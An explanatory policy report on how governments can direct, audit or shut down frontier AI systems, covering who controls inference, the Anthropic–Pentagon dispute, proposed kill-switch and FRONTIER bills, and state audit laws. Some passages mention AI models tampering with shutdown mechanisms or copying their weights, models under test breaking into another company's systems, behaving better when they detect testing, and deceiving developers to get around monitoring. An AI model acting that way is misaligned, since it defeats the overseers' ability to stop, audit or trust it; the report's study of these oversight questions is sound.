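# Government power to direct, audit or shut down advanced AI systems, and whether operators can defeat it

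## Who controls an advanced AI system today

Governments have begun to claim legal powers to direct, inspect and shut down the most capable AI systems, which private companies build and run. Most of these powers are new. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey guided by more than 100 experts, found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of them into law. How effective a legal power is depends on who has access to the machines that run the systems.

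### Weights, inference and two ways to release a model

The laws mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Legislators usually define them by how much computing power or money went into training, because both can be measured.

An advanced AI model is physically a file containing an enormous quantity of numbers, called weights, that are set by training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of advanced models, explains that the weights determine how a model behaves because they set how much each part of the input counts.

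Running a trained model is called inference. A server loads the weights, takes in a user's message and computes the reply a fragment at a time. An "agent", a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, runs the model in a loop in which software executes each command the model produces and feeds the result back in. The weights are a file that can be copied, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, wherever they are. A popular model runs as many identical copies on many servers, so switching it off means stopping every copy or blocking requests before they reach the servers.

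A company can also change what a system will do for customers without changing its weights. In June 2026 the developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of customers. According to the launch notice from AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, the two are the same model. Only Fable comes with safety classifiers, which are filters that screen for dangerous uses.

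Users reach a hosted model over the internet while its weights stay on the operator's servers. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the label "open source" is mostly wrong for such models, since the release seldom includes the training data or the process that produced the weights. They also stress that a developer can release a hosted model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them afterward.

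### Who can stop a chat model

A running AI model involves four kinds of party: the developer that trained it, the operator that runs it and offers it to others, the cloud provider that owns the machines, and the user who sends requests. The developer and operator are often, but not always, the same company. Suppose an insurer builds a chat assistant for its policyholders on Claude Fable 5 and rents the model through AWS.

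AWS sells the model by two routes, and the choice between them determines which company can shut it down. On "Claude Platform on AWS", Anthropic operates the model and AWS handles billing and sign-in. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's own model service, AWS runs the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, the developer's guide to one of Bedrock's two entry points, AWS manages the infrastructure there and Anthropic's staff have no access to it. If the insurer picks that route, Anthropic cannot reach the copy of the model that talks to policyholders.

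The parties' means then look roughly like this. The times are estimates, and would depend on how well each company had rehearsed.

| Party | Within minutes | Within days | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (developer) | Stop the copies it serves itself; ask AWS to stop the rest | Supply a corrected version | Stop inference on AWS's machines directly |
| AWS (cloud provider and, here, operator) | Stop the model, slow it, or block an account | Move customers to another version | Stop the copies that Anthropic serves itself |
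| The insurer (business user) | Block the model in its own account | Rebuild the assistant on another model | Stop the model for anyone else |
| A policyholder (end user) | Close the chat | Take the question elsewhere | Stop the assistant |

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* reports the cloud provider's announcement that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. This is good evidence that Anthropic needed a second company to carry out the order. The department had allowed 90 minutes, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). AWS's notice, preserved by an outage tracker in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), appeared about four hours after the order reached Anthropic. This is weak evidence of how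 quickly access ended, because the cut-off may have come before or after the notice.

Besides being able to turn Bedrock on or off, AWS enforces limits on how many requests a customer may send per minute and sets the date on which it retires a model from the service. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)* warns customers that this date can differ from the developer's own schedule. The insurer, as a customer, has much less control. It can block its own account from using every Bedrock model except Amazon's own, with a few lines of configuration that AWS has published.

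The service also runs in many places, so there is no single building to visit. Anthropic lists 27 AWS regions for it, from Cape Town to São Paulo, and a "global" setting that routes requests among them. Two questions from the same policyholder may be processed in different countries.

### Legal authority and technical capability

No government appears in the table. Officials cannot directly stop a model running on someone else's servers, and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which two members of the U.S. House introduced in July, would not change that. Under the bill, the company would carry out any shutdown itself, and the Department of Homeland Security would get no direct access to its servers, as Anadolu Agency explained.

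To control an advanced AI system, a government needs both legal authority and technical capability, and it can have either without the other. Legal authority is the right to give an order that the recipient is legally required to obey. Technical capability is the practical means to carry out that order on a running system.

A developer that has published its model's weights can do little more than delete the download page if it receives a valid order to withdraw the model. Tse and colleagues count gating access, monitoring use and rolling back a release among the controls that a developer gives up on publication. A correction to an open-weight model reaches only those who choose to install it, whereas a company that hosts a model can correct it for every user at once. Someone who has stripped out the safeguards can also pass the altered copy to many others. Z.AI, a Chinese company that has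 published large models of its own, co-wrote the framework, which makes this admission more persuasive than it would be from a company that sells closed models. Tse and colleagues also say that the largest open models take so much computing power and skill to run that the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors. An order might therefore still work if it went to the firms able to run such a model instead of the developer.

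The opposite case is a system that starts doing damage from its own company's servers. The company's engineers can stop it, but perhaps nobody outside can lawfully make them. In remarks reported in Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), Representative Ted Lieu, one of the bill's two sponsors, argued that US law doesn't require companies to keep a mechanism for shutting down their own systems, and that the government needs "clear authority" to act. He was promoting his own bill, and existing law may reach further than he suggests. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) judged the legal authority for the June order plausible, though he found the facts unclear. But that order rested on export controls. Tech Policy Press observed that legislators designed those for the transfer of an identifiable item from one party to another, and that officials were now applying them to a service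 anyone can use at any time.

The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a duty on developers to maintain a technical shutdown capability and a separate power for the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a slowdown or shutdown. It is unclear whether such an order could take effect in time. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said he thought it "very unlikely" that officials could immediately use such a law to solve a cyber intrusion. An older proposal, *An AI 'Kill Switch'* by the campaign group ControlAI, partly addresses this problem. It described the switch as a set of procedures more than a device and called for drills, such as a five-minute shutdown of all advanced AI services every six months. Without some such drill, a company's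 claim that it can shut down its system would be untested.

### An order to a company and an instruction to a machine

A government order to shut down an AI system goes to a company. Unlike a model, a company has assets and officers, so a court can enforce the order and a fine can hurt the company. The company has to work out which copies, customers and countries the order covers, then make the technical changes. The result can be broader than the order's text. The June order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

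The last step in this chain is the instruction to the machine. An engineer could type a request to stop, which works only if the model complies. The engineer could also end the process on the server, which works whether or not the model complies, unless it has already tampered with the shutdown mechanism or copied its weights elsewhere.

The legislation before the U.S. Congress treats these levels separately. An emergency order goes to a "covered entity", which is a company. Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the technology down is one of the events that permit such an order. The wording does not require the saboteur to be a machine, so an employee who blocked a shutdown would seem to fit it too.

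### The powers to direct, to audit and to shut down

The power to direct is the power to order a company to make, change, supply or operate a system in a specified way. For example, a ministry might demand a version without certain filters for its own use, or an extra filter for everyone else.

The power to audit is the power to test a model, inspect premises, read records or require reports. An audit does not by itself change the system, but without one a government has only the company's word that it has obeyed. In the case of the insurer's assistant, an auditor could easily go to the wrong company. According to Anthropic, Bedrock's own rules govern how data is handled there, and activity logs go to AWS's logging tools, so an inspector with powers over only the developer might see little of what the model had been doing.

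The power to shut down covers any order to suspend, restrict or end the running of a system, including orders to slow a model, block some of its users or disable one capability. It can overlap with the power to direct. For example, an order to move customers back to an earlier version stops one system and requires the operator to run another.

### Seven parts of a control law

Laws that grant these powers vary widely in length and vocabulary, but a reader can analyze any of them with the same seven questions.

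1. Whom does the law bind? In the insurer's case a duty on developers reaches Anthropic, which cannot touch the Bedrock servers, and a duty on operators reaches AWS. The Kill Switch bill attaches to operating a system, offering it to others and earning money from it. Having trained the model is not enough.
2. Who may give the order? It could be one minister, an agency that must consult others first, or a court. Each extra signature makes the order slower and also harder to abuse.
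3. What is the trigger, the event or finding that must come before an order? If the law waits for deaths or large losses, the order comes late. If a bare reference to national security is enough, an official can act on almost anything. It also matters whether behaviour during a test counts.
4. Which measures does the law permit? An official who can only choose between nothing and a full stop will hesitate over a system on which hospitals or banks depend.
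5. How does the government check compliance? The weakest method is a letter in which the company confirms that it has obeyed. Logs and on-site inspection are stronger, provided that the government employs people who can read what they find.
6. What review is available? This covers who can overturn the order, how fast, and whether the company must obey in the meantime. For a company whose only product is offline, a right of appeal that takes a year is worth little.
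7. What is the penalty? The figure means something only next to what the company earns by carrying on. And no fine, however large, can make a developer recall weights that it has already published.

In the United States these questions became practical in the summer of 2026. Within about six weeks, the Commerce Department issued its June order, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Lieu and his colleague Nathaniel Moran introduced their bill in the U.S. Congress as H.R. 9917. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. Lawmakers had by then taken up the idea of a kill switch, but Klaassen and Frazier considered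 it still dangerously unclear who would pull it, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

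## The power to direct: when a government tells a company what its model must do

A direction order requires a particular company to act, whether or not it wants to. Suppose a defense ministry wants a model to translate intercepted messages. If it tries to buy the service, the developer may refuse or attach conditions. If it asks the legislature for a rule that binds every developer, that is regulation. If it orders one company to supply the model by Friday, that is a direction order. A shutdown order would require less, since the company would only have to stop.

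A developer may accept one of these powers and resist another. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei also wanted protection against political favoritism. Less than four months earlier, Amodei had refused to supply a model on the government's terms.

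### What the Defense Production Act lets a president require

The US government's broadest power to direct companies comes from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president steer private industry for national defense. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two powers in the act.

A priority order requires a company to serve the government before its other customers. If Anthropic had promised computing capacity to a bank and the Pentagon placed a priority order for the same capacity, Anthropic would have to serve the Pentagon first. The Pentagon would get the same product as everyone else, only sooner. Agencies regularly use this power for software as well as hardware. It was not at issue in 2026.

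The Act also lets the president make a capable company accept a contract. He can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense. The government used this allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War. Presidents have barely used it since, so its limits are largely untested. The Act's most recent extension ran through September 2026. Trump invoked another part of the Act on October 22, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, so at least some of it evidently remained in force.

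Whether the Act reaches an AI model depends on what the government asks for. It might ask a developer only to drop the usage limits in its contract, without changing the model. The government's best argument would be that the model's weights and capabilities stay the same, and that the allocation power lets the president set conditions. Anthropic's best answer is that the limits are part of what it sells, and that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without them. A Commerce Department regulation partly supports Anthropic, because it lets companies reject a priority order for something they don't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet their regular terms. But the department can direct them to accept it anyway. Anthropic had also given the military looser terms than it gave commercial customers, which makes it harder to argue that the terms are inseparable from the product. Rozenshtein thought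 the broad allocation language arguably favored the government.

A demand to retrain the model is much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. The government could point to the Act's definition of "services", which includes developing a critical technology item, and some agencies already read the Act as covering products that a company doesn't ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court, argues that if Congress meant the Act to reach that far, it should have said so clearly. The Supreme Court has recently reasoned similarly under the "major questions doctrine", which makes courts skeptical of claims to vast authority based on ambiguous text. The FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones is a partial precedent. A magistrate judge in New York refused, though the FBI was relying on a much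 weaker statute. Anthropic could also argue that training a model is expression, which the First Amendment would protect from compulsion, but courts have not settled that question.

Dodge, an expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, said that either demand would be unprecedented in the Act's history. The lack of precedent makes a court's decision hard to predict, but based on the Act's text, an order to drop the usage limits would probably have had a fair chance in court, and an order to retrain the model a poor one.

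An order to drop a contract clause would also be easier to enforce than an order to retrain a model. A company can delete a clause in an afternoon, but retraining needs its researchers, perhaps for weeks, and officials would find it hard to tell whether a bad result was due to their reluctance. But refusing an order under the Act carries criminal penalties, so a company would most likely comply under protest and ask a court to intervene within days. Rozenshtein pointed out that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behavior. Rozenshtein later filed a brief on Anthropic's side, which gives the points he conceded to the government some extra weight.

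### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on emails and declarations from both sides. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, used a special version called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits itself, because it could not see the department's prompts and could not alter a model or switch it off after delivery. Apart from anything the model's training led it to refuse, the Pentagon was already technically able to use Claude as it liked, but it also wanted the right to do so.

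In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its limits with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and mass surveillance. In emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar language to be added to every AI contract. A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in the uses that worried Anthropic and said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal anyway, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. So the two sides disagreed more about who would decide what was lawful than about particular operations.

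Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If he didn't, the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shuts a company out of military contracts, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

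On February 27 President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments like the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. By then, Lawfare reported, the administration had apparently dropped its Defense Production Act threat. But the posts still came close to ordering Anthropic to provide its services. Hegseth announced that the company would keep serving the department for up to six months, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. Amodei had already offered to help with a handover, so these demands didn't have to be tested.

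After the announcement, Hegseth signed determinations under two separate statutes on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its letter, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the statutes provide for review in different courts.

The first court rulings were mixed. Judge Lin in California blocked the government's actions on March 26. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation made under the other statute, citing the war with Iran. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of wartime procurement. Anthropic had told the California court that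 the full set of restrictions could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The estimate is Anthropic's own, but it gives an idea of how much pressure a government can apply as a customer.

The final rulings came out in opposite directions.

| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
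| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate it |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes, and nothing suggested that Anthropic did | No |
| Why the government acted | Largely because Anthropic criticized it in public | Because contract talks failed |
| Skipped procedures | Serious | Harmless |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful, permanent injunction | Designation stands |

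The two rulings are legally compatible because the statutes use different words. The appeals court did not dispute that the narrower statute requires a bad motive, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge would have required a bad motive under the broader statute too.

The courts also interpreted the same events differently. The D.C. Circuit majority found it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate in the middle of an operation, partly because it had refused researchers' questions at one agency. Judge Lin examined an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, apparently the same one, and found that the agency was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov and that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem. Her account is more detailed,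 but it doesn't entirely remove the government's worry, since a specially trained model can also refuse.

By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could tamper with models already in military hands, leaving only its argument about training. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company has no access afterward. Every developer shapes its models through training, so the same reasoning could apply to other developers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics firm that won't send staff into a war zone without protection would also become a supply-chain risk.

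The case for the government is that an army can't plan around a supplier's moral objections. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objected to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of a critical tool. Thayer works at a policy institute allied with the administration and had filed a brief for the government, but the objection is serious. It is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Judge Lin agreed it was free to do, but a weaker reason for telling unrelated companies to cut their ties with Anthropic. The government eventually conceded that no statute authorized that part of Hegseth's announcement.

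Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, warning that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought this one likely to succeed. Morse reasoned that the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

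The request still appeared to be pending at the start of December 2026. The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its contracts under the broader statute, while the California injunction blocks the rest. According to Mondaq, contractors need to remove Claude only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Because the administration never invoked the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, neither court decided whether a president can use the Act to direct an AI company.

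### Whose instructions a model follows

The leading developers have published rules on whose instructions their models should follow.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, names three parties whose instructions count: Anthropic, the businesses that build on the model, and users. Claude should generally trust Anthropic most and users least, though it may refuse any of them. A government agency's instructions count only if it is a customer. Claude should treat instructions from other sources, such as a document, as information to consider, so a minister's order pasted into a chat would carry no authority of its own. Anthropic also wants Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

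Anthropic gives its own official decision-making processes final authority on questions of safety and oversight. It says this is because current laws and norms make it responsible for the model, not because it has any special wisdom. If Congress gave that responsibility to a public official, the same argument would seem to favor the official. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company acknowledges that specialized models may not fully fit it, so it is unclear how much of it applies to Claude Gov.

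The late-2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank instructions in a "chain of command": OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then its system-level instructions, then instructions from developers, then those from users. Governments have no rank here either. OpenAI also lists mass surveillance among the harms that its models should never facilitate. Yet it announced a deal with the Pentagon on the day that Anthropic's collapsed, and Amodei, in a leaked memo to his staff, dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, so his opinion proves little about the deal. But outsiders can't tell from published rules what a company has agreed to in a classified contract, and either company can change its rules at any time.

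### A law of obedience to a named official

A legislature could try to bypass the company by requiring that every frontier model be built to obey authenticated orders from a named official. No such law exists, but considering one makes the difficulties concrete.

The model would need proof of who sent an order, because it receives text and anyone can type that they are the Secretary of Homeland Security. The usual solution is a digital signature. The official keeps a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the words of the order to produce a signature, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the order. The check fails if even one word has been changed. Each order would also need a serial number and an expiry date so that nobody could reuse an old order.

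The check on whether an order is genuine would most likely run as ordinary software on the operator's server, which would pass the result to the model. The company would therefore still stand between the government and the model, and could disable the check. Anyone with the weights might also be able to retrain the model not to obey government orders.

A stolen key would be a disaster, because the thief could command every frontier model in the country. The law could reduce this risk by giving keys to five officials and requiring any three to sign. If each key has a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance that a thief gets at least three is about 1 in 100,000. Splitting the keys also makes it more likely that an order can be signed in an emergency. If each official is out of reach 10 percent of the time, a lone keyholder would miss one emergency in ten, while a group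 of five would fall short of three signers less than once in a hundred. These figures assume that the officials are independent. If one president appoints all five and can dismiss them, five keys may offer little more protection than one.

A signature also doesn't show that an order is lawful. Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic came from the right official, in plain words, and had no basis in statute. A model that obeyed every authenticated order would have helped to enforce it. The legislature could have the model judge lawfulness, but then the model would hold the kind of veto that Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking. Requiring a judge to sign each order would be safer but slower. Perhaps the most workable limit is a short list of permitted commands, such as slowing down, stopping, preserving logs or returning to an earlier version. Software can check whether an order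 is on a list far more easily than whether it is legal, and a shorter list leaves less room for abuse.

A law that names a person to direct models fails when that person dies or loses office, so it would have to name the office instead, but governments often reorganize offices. The Pentagon's own rules required the Under Secretary for Intelligence to assess the risk before a designation. Michael, who held a different post and was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote the assessment instead, and said that his office had taken over the task after a reorganization. Judge Lin held that this broke the rules. A model would have had to decide immediately whether Michael's office had the authority. It could not rely on its training, because a deployed model's weights don't change when an official resigns. It would have to consult a directory of current officials, and whoever edits that directory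 would in effect choose who commands the models.

A model might also receive conflicting orders. A minister might order it to continue a task that a court has ordered it to stop, so courts would need keys too, and a rule that their keys outrank the minister's. Even that would not settle every conflict, as the two rulings on Anthropic show. Other countries could also pass the same law for models running on their territory. If the dispute is over whether to stop, the model could follow the more cautious order until someone resolves it. If one official tells it to release a document and another tells it to delete the same document, neither order is clearly more cautious, and the safest default may be to do neither and alert both officials.

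### Building agents to follow the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all in government, should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. Such an agent would refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, whoever gave the order. Earlier scholars mostly imagined translating a few legal rules into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language. They would place legal duties directly on the agents, much as the law already does with corporations.

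The case for law-following agents is strongest for government work. An official who wants to do something illegal usually needs subordinates, and some of them will refuse, leak or resign. If obedient agents replace those subordinates, that check disappears. A law-following agent would restore part of it. It would also avoid some of the trouble over succession, because its duty not to commit a crime doesn't depend on who is in charge.

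The agent would still have to interpret the law, often without knowing all the facts. A soldier's order to fire may be lawful or criminal depending on intelligence the agent has never seen. Refusing whenever it is unsure would make it the unreliable tool the Pentagon feared, but it would give little protection if it deferred whenever an official assured it that an order was lawful. O'Keefe and colleagues present their work as a first step and leave many such questions open. Training may also fail to produce reliable legal judgment, and only testing could show whether it had.

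Requiring AI agents to follow the law would not have ended the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon either. An agent that does anything lawful for its user is close to what Hegseth demanded. Amodei objected to surveillance because the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible, and an agent that followed the law perfectly could still carry out the surveillance he objected to.

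## The power to audit: testing, inspection and reporting in the United States

The Pentagon's case against Anthropic was based on a fear about how Claude might behave during an operation. An audit by someone other than the developer is meant to test such fears against evidence. In practice, "audit" refers to four activities that differ greatly in what they can establish.

The cheapest way to audit an AI developer is to collect documents, such as its safety policy, test results and logs. An auditor can learn from these what the company promised, who approved a release and whether anyone objected, but can't confirm that the model behaves as described, because the company wrote the documents. If a developer reports that its filters block 99 percent of requests for help with weapons, the auditor can check the figure against the attached data, but not whether the developer picked easy requests.

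Incident reports show that something went wrong in real use, and they may reveal a weakness that nobody thought to test for. An absence of reports is harder to interpret, because the company may have had no incidents, its staff may not have been looking, or they may have decided that what they saw didn't meet the legal definition.

If outside testers send a model 3,000 requests for help with a dangerous task and it refuses them all, they can be 95 percent confident that it would comply with fewer than about one such request in 1,000. If users send 100,000 such requests a day, as many as 100 could still succeed. The calculation assumes that the testers' requests resemble those of real attackers, and that the model doesn't behave better when it can tell it is being tested. Testing is better at proving that a model can do something than that it can't, because a failure may only mean that the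 testers didn't find the right prompt.

An inspector on site can check who has access to the weights, whether the filters are on and which model is running. To identify the model, the inspector could use a program to compute a short fingerprint of the weights file and compare it with the fingerprint of the model that the testers examined. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so a match shows that the files are the same. It doesn't show how the model behaves or rule out another copy in another building. A government would need a similar visit to confirm that a company had obeyed a shutdown order.

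### Audits under state law

Illinois is the only state that will require independent audits of frontier developers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the annual duty in SB 315 begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later. The law also has rules on the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the report. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the developer must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years.

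Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes something narrower, an audit of compliance with the law's framework requirements. A framework is the developer's own written policy for finding and limiting catastrophic risks. An auditor could truthfully report that a developer had run every test in its policy on schedule, even if the tests were too weak to find anything.

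The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* also sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk. The risk must be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If a model contributed to a hundred separate accidents that each killed two people, they would not meet this threshold.

California has regulated AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) already makes large developers publish a framework. On September 9, 2026, the governor signed two more laws, about the auditors who might check such a framework. One of them, SB 813, gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. No developer or operator has to engage such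 an organization or undergo an audit, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, says that it establishes independent evaluations of AI but also calls it a voluntary framework, which is the more accurate description.

The other law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not evaluate their own work and must disclose any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. Without that disclosure, readers of a clean report might not know that the company had withheld records.

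AB 1405 has weaker rules for what happens after the audit. The auditor must give the report to the company, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months afterward. The final version only bars individuals from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work there later has a reason to be lenient.

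New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires no independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it also has no protection for whistleblowers. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel for employees, which can make an audit more useful because an employee may know which records the auditor never saw. Both states require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

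These duties apply without an order from any official. The Illinois audit requirement takes effect based on a company's size and the date, and an incident triggers the deadline for a report. Enforcement, however, depends on officials. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, according to Wilson Sonsini, and both Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts. California's disclosure law also leaves civil penalties to the attorney general, but it lets employees sue over retaliation. A developer that skips its audit in Illinois is therefore unlikely to be penalized if the attorney general has other priorities.

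### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American audit scheme is still a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. It comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The July 22 text would have the Commerce Department oversee frontier developers through a new Under Secretary for AI Security.

| | Illinois | California | New York | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
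|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2028 | Optional | Not required | Yearly, with further reports at least every six months on the largest developers |
| Deadline to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Private lawsuits | Expressly barred | Employees can sue over retaliation | Expressly barred | Against a licensed verifier, for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury |

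The bill applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. (The printed text has "10✖26", clearly a misprint for 10^26.) A cluster of 100,000 chips, each completing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days.

The audit duties also depend on a developer's revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A company has to meet both tests, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion but had no revenue would be exempt from the audits. The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them, which could become a serious gap if better methods let smaller companies train dangerous models with less computing power.

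The duties fall on whoever trained the model, so in the insurer's case Anthropic's auditor would have no right to see the AWS servers. The bill also gives federal officials no right to enter a developer's premises, although they could demand a verifier's full report and the material behind it. The European Commission, by comparison, has the power to evaluate models itself.

Every large developer would have to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed verification organization to judge whether the framework was good enough. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its planned changes, and the verifier another seven to say whether they were adequate.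 The Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

The bill treats precautions as good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a verifier estimates a 2 percent chance of a disaster costing $100 billion, the expected loss is $2 billion, and a developer could plausibly argue that its model is worth far more than that to the economy. A very useful model could therefore pass despite a serious risk, even if the people it endangered did not benefit. A reasonable argument for this test is that a fixed limit on risk might block a model that would save more lives than it endangered. But the test requires credible estimates of both the benefits and the risks, and nobody is likely to have them for a new model.

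The verifiers' incentives are mixed too. A developer would choose and pay its verifier. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's license if models the verifier had approved proved not to meet the standard, unless it had flagged the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This would give verifiers a reason to report problems. But the bill would also make them immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so someone injured by a careless assessment could not recover damages from the verifier.

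Developers would have to report any "critical safety incident". The term covers unauthorized access to a model's weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. It is unclear whether the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models would have qualified. If the harm was below the catastrophic threshold, that might depend on whether OpenAI had lost control of the models, and the bill doesn't define "loss of control".

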